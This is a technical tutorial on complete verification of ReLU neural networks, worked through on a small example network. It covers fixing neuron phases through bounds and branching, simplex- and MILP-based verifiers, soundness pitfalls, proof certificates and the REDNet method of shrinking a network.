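# Fixing ReLU phases and deducing dependencies between neuron activation states in neural network verification

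## ReLU networks, activation phases and the search a complete verifier makes

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, which testing on sample inputs cannot do. A widely used test case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks that take in the positions and speeds of two aircraft and recommend a turn or no turn. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left infinitely many situations untested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved statements about whole regions of inputs, for instance that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a range of situations with the intruder directly ahead.

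Such proofs are hard because of the ReLU neuron, a very common building block that either passes its input through or outputs zero. A verifier that must always reach a definite answer may have to consider every combination of these two behaviours, and each extra neuron doubles the number. Verifiers stay practical largely by ruling out combinations, either by proving that a neuron can behave in only one way on the region being checked or by proving that one neuron's behaviour forces another's.

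### What a ReLU network computes

A network's neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by constants called weights, then adds up the products and another constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit". It is in the active phase if z ≥ 0, when it outputs z, and in the inactive phase if z < 0, when it outputs 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

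This example network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs x1 and x2, four neurons in the first layer, two in the second, and one output y. The letters a to f name both the neurons and their pre-activations.

- a = x1 + x2 + 3
- b = x1 − x2 − 3
- c = x1
- d = x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1
- e = ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) − 0.2
- f = ReLU(a) − ReLU(c) + ReLU(d) − 3
- y = ReLU(e) + ReLU(f)

At x1 = x2 = 1, for example, the first layer has pre-activations 5, −3, 1 and 0.5. So e = 0 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and f = 5 − 1 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.5, and the output is 2.3.

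### What a verification query asks

A verification query is the question of whether some input in a region makes the output satisfy a condition, usually an undesired one. For the example network, suppose both inputs range over [−1, 1] and the query is whether y ≥ 3 is possible. A single such input, called a counterexample because it refutes the safety property y < 3, is enough to answer yes, while answering no requires a proof that covers every point of the square. The output of 2.3 at the corner (1, 1) is therefore not enough to answer the query.

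In the field's annual contest, the specification defines a counterexample, so the desired answer is "unsatisfiable", which means that the property holds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A verifier is complete if, with enough time, it reaches a definite answer to any query. Incomplete verifiers are often faster but sometimes return "unknown".

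### Why known phases make the query easy

If the phase of every neuron is known, each max can be replaced with a linear expression. An active neuron outputs z, and the query gains the inequality z ≥ 0. An inactive neuron outputs 0, and the query gains z ≤ 0. Both phases allow z = 0, but the output there is 0 either way. The query is then a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over real numbers, for which fast and mature algorithms exist.

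Take the phases that occur at the corner (1, 1), where b is inactive and the other five neurons are active. Substituting gives

- e = x1 − 0.2
- f = (x1 + x2 + 3) − x1 + (x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1) − 3 = x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1
- y = e + f = 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.2

The query is now whether the square contains a point that satisfies the six phase inequalities and also 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.2 ≥ 3. No such point exists, because the left side never exceeds 2.3 on the square.

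That settles one phase configuration, which is an assignment of a phase to each neuron. Six neurons with two phases each allow 2^6 = 64 configurations, and n neurons allow 2^n. Solving 64 tiny linear programs is easy, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10^90 configurations. No known method always avoids this exponential growth, since Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In practice, many configurations match no input, and a verifier can discard others in bulk, though it needs bounds to do so.

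### Interval arithmetic

Bounds are proved limits l and u on a neuron's pre-activation z, with l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. Interval arithmetic finds them with the least computation, working through the network layer by layer. The upper bound u is the pre-activation computed with the largest possible value of every incoming number that has a positive weight and the smallest possible value of every one that has a negative weight. The lower bound l uses the reverse. The neuron's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and these two numbers are used to compute the bounds in the next layer.

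| Neuron | Lower bound l | Upper bound u | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| b | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| d | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| e | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| f | −3 | 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 |

The bounds in the last row are 1 − 1 + 0 − 3 = −3 and 5 − 0 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.5. Adding the largest outputs of e and f gives y ≤ 0.8 + 2.5 = 3.3. An upper bound below 3 would have settled the query, but 3.3 is too high, so intervals alone leave it open.

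The bound on f is too loose. For f to reach 2.5, ReLU(a) must be 5, which happens only at x1 = x2 = 1, and ReLU(c) must be 0, which requires x1 ≤ 0. Interval arithmetic treats the outputs of a and c as if they could vary separately, although both depend on x1. Intervals are exact in the first layer because the inputs vary independently, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. In later layers, the errors compound. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, survey the usual remedy, which is to carry linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of numbers, so that shared inputs can cancel. This takes more computation but gives much tighter bounds.

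### Branch-and-bound

Most modern verifiers combine bounds with case splitting in a scheme called branch-and-bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole query. If these bounds do not settle the query, it picks a neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of zero and creates two branches, one that assumes the neuron is active and one that assumes it is inactive. It then computes new bounds in each branch and repeats the procedure. A branch closes when its bounds, or a linear program, show that it contains no counterexample. The search ends when every branch has closed or the verifier finds a counterexample.

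In the example network, splitting on c cuts the square in half, because c is x1. In the inactive half, x1 is at most 0, and the same interval calculation gives a ≤ 4, d ≤ −0.5 and f ≤ 4 − 0 + 0 − 3 = 1, while e = −0.2. So y ≤ 1, which closes this branch and the 32 configurations in which c is inactive. In the active half, the intervals still give y ≤ 3.3, so the search must continue.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes each node of the resulting tree as a list of the phases assumed so far. A full tree for n neurons would have 2^n leaves, so the verifier needs to close branches near the root. How early branches close depends a good deal on which neuron the verifier splits on. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example network with two ReLUs where splitting on one closes a branch immediately, while splitting on the other leaves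 both branches undecided.

The strongest tools still work this way. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on graphics processors and uses them in a branch-and-bound search. The tools in second and third place also use branch-and-bound, according to their teams' descriptions in Ladner and colleagues. Two older designs matter just as much for what follows, because much of the work on deducing phases was developed within them.

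### Simplex with lazy splitting

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs that adjusts the values of variables until all of them lie within their bounds. Katz and colleagues give each neuron two variables, one for the pre-activation and one for the output, and allow the two to disagree temporarily. If the current values put the pre-activation of c at 0.5 and its output at 0, Reluplex can repair the pair by raising the output to 0.5 or by lowering the pre-activation to 0. Either change may push another variable out of its bounds, which later simplex steps must correct. Reluplex splits lazily, branching on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also tightens bounds during the search, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the phases of all the rest. The search can still be long. One ACAS Xu property took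 1,522,384 splits across 41 networks, and the run timed out on four more networks.

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex and has since moved away from the original repair loop. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current default procedure, DeepSoI, which adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying output = max(0, z) and tries to reduce this total to zero. If it reaches zero, the current values form a genuine counterexample. When Marabou splits, it chooses the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. It also recomputes bounds at every new search state, by default with a method tighter than plain intervals, and stores each split only as a changed bound on a variable.

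### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

The other design hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Write v for the output of a neuron with pre-activation z and bounds l < 0 < u, and add a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1. The big-M encoding of the ReLU then consists of four inequalities:

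- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u·δ
- v ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 gives the inactive phase. The third inequality and v ≥ 0 force v = 0, so v ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. Setting δ = 1 gives the active phase. The fourth inequality becomes v ≤ z, which with v ≥ z forces v = z, so v ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. In each case, the remaining inequality only repeats that z lies within its bounds.

A MILP solver starts by letting every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, neither does the query. If it has a solution but some δ is a fraction, the solver branches on δ = 0 and δ = 1, which fixes the neuron in each of its two phases in turn. Each node of the resulting search tree requires solving one linear program. How well this works depends on how many neurons need a δ and how tight their bounds are, according to Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020)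 in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*.

The name "big-M" comes from a cruder version of the encoding that uses a single large constant M in place of u and −l. Liu and colleagues note that M must be at least as large as every |l| and |u|, since otherwise the encoding can give wrong answers. A large M keeps the encoding correct but slows the search, because it leaves more room for fractional solutions. For example, neuron d has a true output of 0 at z = 0. When δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities allow v up to about 0.42 with the bounds −2.5 and 0.5, and up to 1.25 with M = 2.5 in place of u and −l.

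Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of looser bounds on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs. Their verifier took 3.52 seconds per image on average. When they replaced each neuron's bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of the extra time went into computing the bounds, but the mean number of nodes explored in the search also rose, from about 2 to 1,279.

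Loose encodings may also explain why early comparisons of the two designs conflict. Katz and colleagues ran the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple ACAS Xu queries. It solved three within about a second and timed out after four hours on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, which used a tighter encoding, was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on digit classifiers. The two comparisons used different networks as well as different encodings, so neither shows which design is better in general. Wu and colleagues treat the designs as complementary, and Marabou 2.0 has an optional mode that computes bounds itself and then passes the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP.

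## What it means for a neuron's phase to be fixed

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, call a ReLU fixed when the bounds on its input or output imply one of its two phases. The verifier then no longer needs to split on that neuron, which halves the number of configurations left to consider. The bounds may hold for the whole input region, only for the counterexamples to one query, or only within one branch, and this determines how long the verifier can rely on the phase.

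| Situation | Where the phase holds | When the verifier must withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron is stable, but nobody has proved it | Every input in the region | Never, though the verifier cannot use it yet |
| Bounds over the region prove the neuron stable | Every input in the region | Never, even if the output condition changes |
| The query's output condition forces the phase | Every counterexample to the query | When the output condition changes |
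| The phase follows from phases assumed in a branch | That branch only | When the search leaves the branch |

### Stable neurons and proofs of stability

Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, define a neuron as stable over an input region if its pre-activation is either at least 0 for every input in the region or at most 0 for every input. A verifier can use this property of the network only after proving it, usually by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation over the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive.

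In the example network, a lies between 1 and 5 and b lies between −5 and −1. The verifier can therefore fix a as active and b as inactive for the whole square, which leaves 2^4 = 16 of the 64 configurations. The bounds on c, d, e and f include both negative and positive values, but that alone does not prove these neurons unstable. Their pre-activations are 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 at (1, 1), and −1, −2.5, −0.2 and −2 at (−1, −1). All four change sign, so they are unstable, and no bounding method, however precise, could prove any of them stable over the square.

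Bounds can be too loose to show that a neuron is stable. Suppose the bias of f were −5 instead of −3. Interval arithmetic would then give an upper bound of 5 − 0 + 0.5 − 5 = 0.5, which leaves the phase undecided. But a is always active, so ReLU(a) = x1 + x2 + 3, and ReLU(c) is never less than x1. Substituting these gives f ≤ x2 − 2 + ReLU(d) ≤ 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the modified neuron is always inactive. A verifier that uses only interval arithmetic might split on f and spend time on an active branch that contains no inputs.

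### Why bounds cannot find every stable neuron

Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding whether a neuron is stable over a region is NP-hard, so every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof builds on the NP-completeness of verification. They start with a network for which it is hard to decide whether the output can reach 0, and attach one more ReLU to that output. The old output becomes the new neuron's pre-activation, so a general test for stability would also decide whether the output can reach 0.

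The construction that Katz and colleagues use to prove NP-completeness illustrates this. It starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true/false variables meets all n requirements in a list. Each requirement is met if at least one of three specified variables has the value stated for it. In the network, each input represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each requirement, the network uses a ReLU to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), where each q is 1 if the corresponding variable has its stated value and 0 if not. The result is 1 if the requirement is met and 0 otherwise, so the results sum to the number of requirements met.

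The last neuron is a ReLU applied to the sum minus (n − 0.5). Its pre-activation is 0.5 if the assignment meets every requirement, and −0.5 or less if it fails any. There are always assignments that fail, since a single requirement is easy to violate. The neuron is therefore stable exactly when no assignment meets all n requirements, so deciding whether it is stable solves the 3-SAT problem. This version assumes that every input is 0 or 1. The full proof adds neurons to handle inputs in between.

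An exact stability test can thus be as hard as the original query, and a verifier would have to run it for every neuron. Computing bounds takes less computation and can prove a neuron stable, but it can miss some stable neurons. Zhong and colleagues accept this limitation and use CROWN, which computes bounds on graphics processors.

### Phases forced by the query

Neuron c is not stable, but it must be active in any counterexample, because the query requires y ≥ 3 and the earlier split on c showed that y is at most 1 when c is inactive. Ruling out the inactive phase fixes c as active, so the verifier can discard 8 of the 16 remaining configurations.

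The conclusion means that c would be active in any counterexample, whether or not one exists. It depends on the threshold. If the query were y ≥ 0.5, the input x1 = −0.1, x2 = 1 would be a counterexample with c inactive, because y is 0.9 there.

A verifier that uses such a phase to replace ReLU(c) with c must also keep the inequality c ≥ 0, so that it considers only inputs for which the replacement is correct. At (−1, 1), for example, c is −1 and the network's output is 0, but the replacement would change the output to 1. For neuron a, the corresponding inequality is redundant because it holds everywhere in the square.

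Some verifiers use the output condition from the start. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, which combines linear programming with a solver for true/false formulas. Planet builds a linear approximation of the network, adds the output condition, and minimises and maximises each neuron's value. The new bounds give a tighter approximation, and Planet repeats the process until the bounds barely change. According to Ehlers, including the output condition makes the bounds tighter. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that Marabou also starts with bounds on the output variables taken from the query.

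A phase fixed this way before any split may hold for the whole region or only for the query, and the final bounds do not show which. The distinction doesn't affect the answer to that query, but it matters for reusing the phase in another query or simplifying the network for the whole region. Zhong and colleagues want to simplify the network, so they exclude bounding methods that use output constraints or phases assumed in a branch, because these can rule out some inputs and make an unstable neuron look stable.

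### Phases fixed inside a branch

In the branch where c is inactive, the bounds already computed for d and e are negative, so both are inactive, although neither is stable over the full square. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as stability relative to the subset of inputs defined by the phases assumed so far. The paper's verifier, VeriStable, looks for such neurons throughout the search.

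These phases remain valid further down the tree because each split only narrows the set of inputs. For the same reason, *Reluplex* and its successors can pass bounds from a branch to its sub-branches, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) lets sub-branches inherit proofs. When the search backtracks, the verifier has to withdraw the phase it assumed at the split and everything it deduced from that assumption.

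Failing to do so can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the query is y ≥ 2, and the verifier moves from the inactive half of c to the active half but still treats d as inactive. It then imposes d ≤ 0, which means x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1. Under that constraint, y is at most 1.3, so the verifier rules out this half too and reports that no counterexample exists. But (1, 1) is a counterexample, with d active and y = 2.3.

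Planet avoids this mistake by labelling each phase with the decision level at which it arose, so that it can remove the right ones. Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou 2.0 stores the bounds and the status of every neuron (active, inactive or unfixed) in data structures that restore their earlier contents on backtracking. Tracking where a bound came from can also save work. Katz and colleagues give the example of a contradiction that appears after eight nested splits but results directly from the fifth, so the solver can undo splits eight, seven and six at once.

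A phase that is first assumed in one branch can later be fixed more widely. If the verifier splits on c at the root and proves that the inactive branch contains no counterexample, then c is active in every counterexample, so its phase is fixed for the whole query. After a split deeper in the tree, the same reasoning fixes the phase only under the assumptions made above that split.

### The rules in a simplex-based solver

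Katz and colleagues state these rules for fixing a phase without a split, where z is the neuron's pre-activation and v its output:

- If z or v has a lower bound above 0, the neuron is active.
- If z has an upper bound below 0, the neuron is inactive.

The rule for v needs a strictly positive lower bound because v ≥ 0 in both phases.

The solver derives new bounds by rearranging a linear equation to isolate one variable and substituting the bounds on the others. Bounds can therefore propagate backwards from the output as well as forwards from the inputs. In the example, y = ReLU(e) + ReLU(f), and the query requires y ≥ 3. Since ReLU(e) is at most 0.8, ReLU(f) must be at least 2.2, so f is active. Likewise, ReLU(f) is at most 2.5, so ReLU(e) must be at least 0.5 and e is active. Both phases are fixed under the query's constraint y ≥ 3, but not across the whole square.

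When the solver fixes a neuron's phase, it applies that phase's constraints, which are z ≥ 0 and v = z if the neuron is active, or z ≤ 0 and v = 0 if it is inactive. The inequality on z already follows from the bounds if the solver used them to deduce the phase, but if it assumed the phase in a split, the inequality is new and excludes part of the region.

Adding the equation v = z during a search is slow, because the solver must recompute its table of equations. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by giving every ReLU an auxiliary variable s = v − z before the search begins. The value of s is 0 when the neuron is active and −z when it is inactive. Neither v nor s can be negative, so setting the upper bound of s to 0 makes the neuron active, and setting the upper bound of v to 0 makes it inactive. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding new equations cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by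 more than half.

Desmartin and colleagues list eight rules that Marabou uses to derive one bound from another. In the table, k stands for any number that meets the stated condition.

| Known bound | Deduced bound | Phase it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | s ≤ 0 | Active |
| v ≥ k, with k > 0 | s ≤ 0 | Active |
| s ≥ k, with k > 0 | v ≤ 0 | Inactive |
| z ≤ k, with k ≥ 0 | v ≤ k | Inactive if k = 0 |
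| v ≤ k | z ≤ k | Inactive if k = 0 |
| z ≥ k, with k ≤ 0 | s ≤ −k | Active if k = 0 |
| s ≤ k | z ≥ −k | Active if k = 0 |
| v ≥ k, with k < 0 | v ≥ 0 | None |

For neuron b, the solver has the bounds z ≤ −1 and v ≥ 0. The equation s = v − z then gives s ≥ 1. A positive lower bound on s implies v ≤ 0, so b is inactive and its output is 0.

### When the pre-activation is exactly zero

Ehlers allows the neuron to be in either phase at z = 0, since the output there is the same in both. Other papers assign z = 0 to one phase. Duong and colleagues, for instance, call a neuron active only if z > 0. The choice does not affect the answer to a query as long as the two branches of a split together cover every input.

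Splitting c into x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0 puts the line x1 = 0 in both branches, which is harmless. If both inequalities were strict, neither branch would include the line, and the verifier could miss a counterexample on it.

A bound of exactly 0 is enough to prove that a neuron is stable. If z ranges from −2 to 0, the verifier can treat the neuron as inactive because its output is always 0. In an example from Duong and colleagues, a first calculation bounds a neuron between −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming then raises the lower bound to 0.0, and the verifier fixes the neuron as active, a conclusion that is only as reliable as the arithmetic used to compute that bound.

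### Rounding errors

Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. A true lower bound of −0.0000001 on a neuron's pre-activation might be computed as 0.0000001. The verifier would then fix the neuron as active and ignore the inputs for which it is inactive. This can hide a counterexample, whereas failing to recognise a stable neuron only makes verification slower.

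Katz and colleagues chose floating-point arithmetic for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of simplex steps. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. If the error exceeded 10^−6, it rebuilt the current equations from the original ones. They say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee their correctness.

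When Planet compared two neuron values during its linear-programming checks, it accepted one as smaller only if the difference was at least 0.0001, its safety margin. With the same margin on a phase test, the verifier would leave a neuron undecided if its computed lower bound were 0.0000001. But it would also leave some stable neurons undecided, including any whose true lower bound is exactly 0. Ehlers used no other protection against rounding, and an error larger than the margin could still cause a wrong conclusion. In the experiments, Planet's answers agreed with those of Yices, a solver that uses exact arithmetic.

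More recent work keeps the fast arithmetic but checks the results afterwards. Marabou can produce a certificate when it finds that a query has no counterexample, and a separate program checks each step. A certificate for a deduced phase has two parts. For neuron b, the first part shows that b = x1 − x2 − 3, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1 together give b ≤ −1. It lists multipliers for the solver's equations, so the checker only has to multiply and add. The second part gives the ReLU rule by which this bound implies an output of 0. As *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains, the multipliers generally cannot justify this step, because it relies on the ReLU's non-linear behaviour.

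Marabou also tests each list of multipliers before adding it to the certificate. According to *PICID* (2025), if the test fails, Marabou marks that part of the search so that an external solver less vulnerable to rounding errors can handle it. The external solver may supply a correct proof or reveal that Marabou made a mistake.

Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 benchmarks on the ACAS Xu networks, which are realistic networks. These certificates contained more than 1.46 million closed branches. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the branches, and a trusted external solver confirmed the rest. At that time, certificates were optional and worked with only some of Marabou's features.

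Marabou's original checker used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic, in a system that can also prove properties of programs. They proved that each of the eight ReLU rules is valid and that the central part of the checker is correct. The new checker is slower than the original, which they attribute largely to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier.

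## Removing fixed ReLUs and rewriting the network

Fixing a neuron's phase leaves the verifier with fewer configurations to search. Replacing the ReLU with a linear equation also reduces the computation in each remaining step, since every linear program and bound calculation then involves fewer variables. In a search with thousands of branches, this reduction applies to each branch.

### Merging variables in a simplex solver

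If a neuron is active throughout the region, its pre-activation variable z equals its output variable v, so one variable can replace both. If it is inactive throughout the region, v is 0 and drops out of every equation.

In Marabou 2.0, described by Wu and colleagues, the preprocessor propagates bounds through all the constraints before the search starts and removes each ReLU constraint that has become linear. It then merges variables it has found to be equal and eliminates constants. This renumbers the remaining variables, so Marabou keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones to report a counterexample to the original query. Bound propagation could be a bottleneck in the first version of Marabou, and a better data structure made propagation about 60 times faster.

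Not counting the auxiliary variables s, the example network has 15 variables: two inputs, a pair for each of the six neurons, and y. Merging the pair for a and removing the output of b leaves 13 variables and four ReLU constraints. The equation b = x1 − x2 − 3 still holds, but nothing else depends on it.

Inside a branch, Marabou changes bounds instead of merging variables. A bound is easy to restore on backtracking, whereas the solver would have to separate merged variables again.

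### Dropping 0/1 variables from a MILP

In a MILP, each undecided ReLU needs a binary variable δ and four big-M inequalities, while a stable neuron needs only v = z or v = 0. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, call the set of all possible assignments to the δ variables the ReLU space. Removing one δ halves this space.

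Removing a and b from the example leaves four δ variables. The query y ≥ 3 also forces c, e and f to be active, so a verifier that uses those phases needs a δ only for d. It keeps the inequalities c ≥ 0, e ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0, and the rest reduces to

- e = x1 − 0.2
- f = (x1 + x2 + 3) − x1 + v − 3 = x2 + v
- y = x1 + x2 + v − 0.2

where v is the output of d. The big-M inequalities give v ≤ 0.5 even when δ is a fraction, so y is at most 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. The solver's first linear program therefore has no solution with y ≥ 3, and the query is settled without any branching.

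### Which inequalities must stay

With δ = 0, the big-M inequalities force v = 0 and z ≤ 0. Replacing all four inequalities with v = 0 drops the condition z ≤ 0. Whether this matters depends on how the verifier determined the phase.

Suppose the query is y ≥ 2.4, just above the true maximum of 2.3, and the verifier splits on c. In the inactive branch, it replaces ReLU(c) with 0. If it omits the constraint x1 ≤ 0, the solver can set x1 = x2 = 1, where f becomes 1 + 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Then y is also 2.5, which gives a false counterexample. With the constraint, y is at most 1 in this branch.

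Neuron d is inactive in the same branch, but the verifier does not need to add d ≤ 0 because x1 ≤ 0 already implies d ≤ −0.5. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's encoding makes this distinction. When their method branches on a neuron, it also fixes all the neurons that depend on it. If the branching neuron is inactive, it gets v = 0 and z ≤ 0, while neurons that become inactive as a result get only v = 0. For active neurons, the definition gives v = z. A neuron that the verifier has only assumed to be active also needs z ≥ 0, which an encoding can impose with a lower bound of 0 on v.

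Dropping the inequality of an implied neuron is not always safe, though. Suppose the bias of e were 0 instead of −0.2, so that e = ReLU(c) on the square. Assuming e is inactive then implies c is inactive. If the verifier replaces ReLU(c) with 0 and drops c ≤ 0, e becomes 0 for every input, so the condition e ≤ 0 no longer excludes inputs with x1 > 0 from the branch. The implication depended on ReLU(c), which the rewriting removed. This cannot happen if the implied neuron is in the same layer as the branching neuron or a later one, because the branching neuron's pre-activation then does not depend on the implied neuron.

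The same circularity explains why c ≥ 0 has to stay when the output condition forces c to be active. The proof that c is active relies on how ReLU(c) affects y, so it may fail once c replaces ReLU(c). With the inequality, the rewritten query has the same counterexamples as the original, even though the network's function has changed.

| How the verifier fixed the phase | What the replacement preserves | Inequality on z |
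|---|---|---|
| Bounds over the whole region | The network's function on the region | Redundant |
| Assumption in a split | The function on that branch | Must stay |
| Implied by a split in the same or an earlier layer | The function on that branch | Redundant if the split's own inequality stays |
| Implied by a split in a later layer | The function on that branch | Must stay |
| Forced by the output condition | The counterexamples to that query | Must stay |

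A verifier may still keep a redundant inequality. It is redundant when every other neuron behaves exactly like a ReLU, but the linear programs inside a MILP search allow fractional δ values, and the inequality may rule some of these out.

### Rewriting the network itself

A simplex solver or a MILP can hold extra inequalities alongside the network, but an ordinary network has only layers, weights and biases, so it cannot store a condition such as x1 ≥ 0. A verifier that produces a smaller network can therefore remove a ReLU only if its neuron is stable over the whole region. The goal is for the two networks to give the same output for every input in a stated domain, which Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) call local equivalence in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*.

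Deleting an inactive neuron is simple, since its output is always 0. For an active neuron, the verifier substitutes its linear expression wherever its output occurs. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, give the general rule: if a neuron feeds into the next one with weight w, multiply its incoming weights and its bias by w and add them to those of the next neuron. Without a and b, the example network becomes

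- c = x1
- d = x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1
- e = ReLU(c) − 0.2
- f = x1 + x2 − ReLU(c) + ReLU(d)
- y = ReLU(e) + ReLU(f)

The bias of 3 in a cancels the −3 in f. The output at (1, 1) is still 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3, and the two networks agree everywhere on the square. They can differ outside it. At (4, 0), for example, b is 1, so the original network outputs 7.8 and the rewritten one outputs 6.8.

The new f takes x1 and x2 directly from the input, bypassing the first layer. Many verifiers can't handle this because they accept only sequential networks, in which each layer feeds only the next one. Zhong and colleagues solve this problem with a construction they call REDNet, short for "reduced network".

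### The REDNet construction

Take a layer of m ReLU neurons from which the inactive ones have already gone. Let V be the list of q values that the layer receives, M1 its m × q matrix of weights and B1 its biases. The next layer has n neurons, with an n × m weight matrix M2 and biases B2. Its pre-activations are

Z = M2·ReLU(M1·V + B1) + B2

Suppose the first k of the m neurons are always active. The construction replaces them in four steps.

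1. Take the first k rows of M1, called R here, and the first k columns of M2, called C. Let B be the first k biases. Because these neurons are always active, their contribution to the next layer is C·(R·V + B), with no ReLU.
2. Multiply this out to get W·V + C·B, where W = C·R. The matrix W has n rows and q columns and connects V directly to the next layer.
3. Create n new ReLU neurons with W as their incoming weights. Connect each one to a different neuron of the next layer with weight 1, so that the outgoing weights form an identity matrix. This makes the network sequential again.
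4. The entries of W·V can be negative, and a ReLU would turn negative values into 0. To prevent this, compute a lower bound for each entry over the region and add a bias β large enough to make W·V + β non-negative. Subtract β again in the next layer.

The layer now has m − k + n neurons. In the proof of equivalence, Zhong and colleagues split the sum for Z into the part that comes from the active neurons and the part that comes from the rest. The second part does not change. The first part is W·V + C·B, and since W·V + β is never negative on the region,

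W·V = ReLU(W·V + β) − β

Substituting this and collecting the constants gives the next layer a bias of B2 + C·B − β. Z and all later layers therefore keep the same values for every input in the region.

The paper's example has two inputs in [−1, 1], five ReLU neurons and two outputs. One neuron is inactive, and the three active ones merge into two neurons that compute x1 − x2 + 1 and 3·x1 + x2 + 7, one for each output. The second expression is always at least 3, but the first can be as low as −1. The first neuron therefore gets a bias of 2 instead of 1, and the output layer subtracts the extra 1.

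### Why the reduction runs backwards

The number of new neurons depends on the width n of the next layer. In the running example, the first layer has one stably active neuron, a, and the next layer has two neurons, e and f, so REDNet would replace a with two new neurons. The one for f would be ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2), with 2 subtracted afterwards. The one for e would have only zero weights, because a does not feed into e.

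Zhong and colleagues therefore begin with the last hidden layer. The output layer after it is usually narrow, with perhaps ten neurons for ten classes. Once the last hidden layer has shrunk, n is also small for the layer before it, and so on back to the input.

The effect is visible in the example network if both inputs are restricted to [0.5, 1]. Interval arithmetic then proves that a, c, e and f are active and b is inactive, so only d remains unstable. Reducing the first layer first would replace two active neurons, a and c, with two new ones, because the next layer contains both e and f. Starting from the end gives a better result:

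- Neurons e and f both feed only y, so n is 1. Adding their weights gives one new neuron, m = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(d), and y = ReLU(m) − 3.2. The terms in ReLU(c) have cancelled. No added bias is necessary, since m is never negative.
- The first layer now feeds a single neuron. The verifier deletes b and replaces a and c with one neuron, p = x1 + x2, which lies between 1 and 2. This gives m = ReLU(p) + ReLU(d) + 3.

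The six ReLUs have become three, of which only d is unstable. At (1, 1), m is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 and y is 2.3, as before.

### Residual networks

A residual network adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Zhong and colleagues convert such networks into sequential ones before removing stable neurons. They express operations such as convolution, addition and concatenation as sums of linear maps, which may start from different layers. Their algorithm multiplies consecutive linear maps into one and adds together maps in a sum that start from the same layer.

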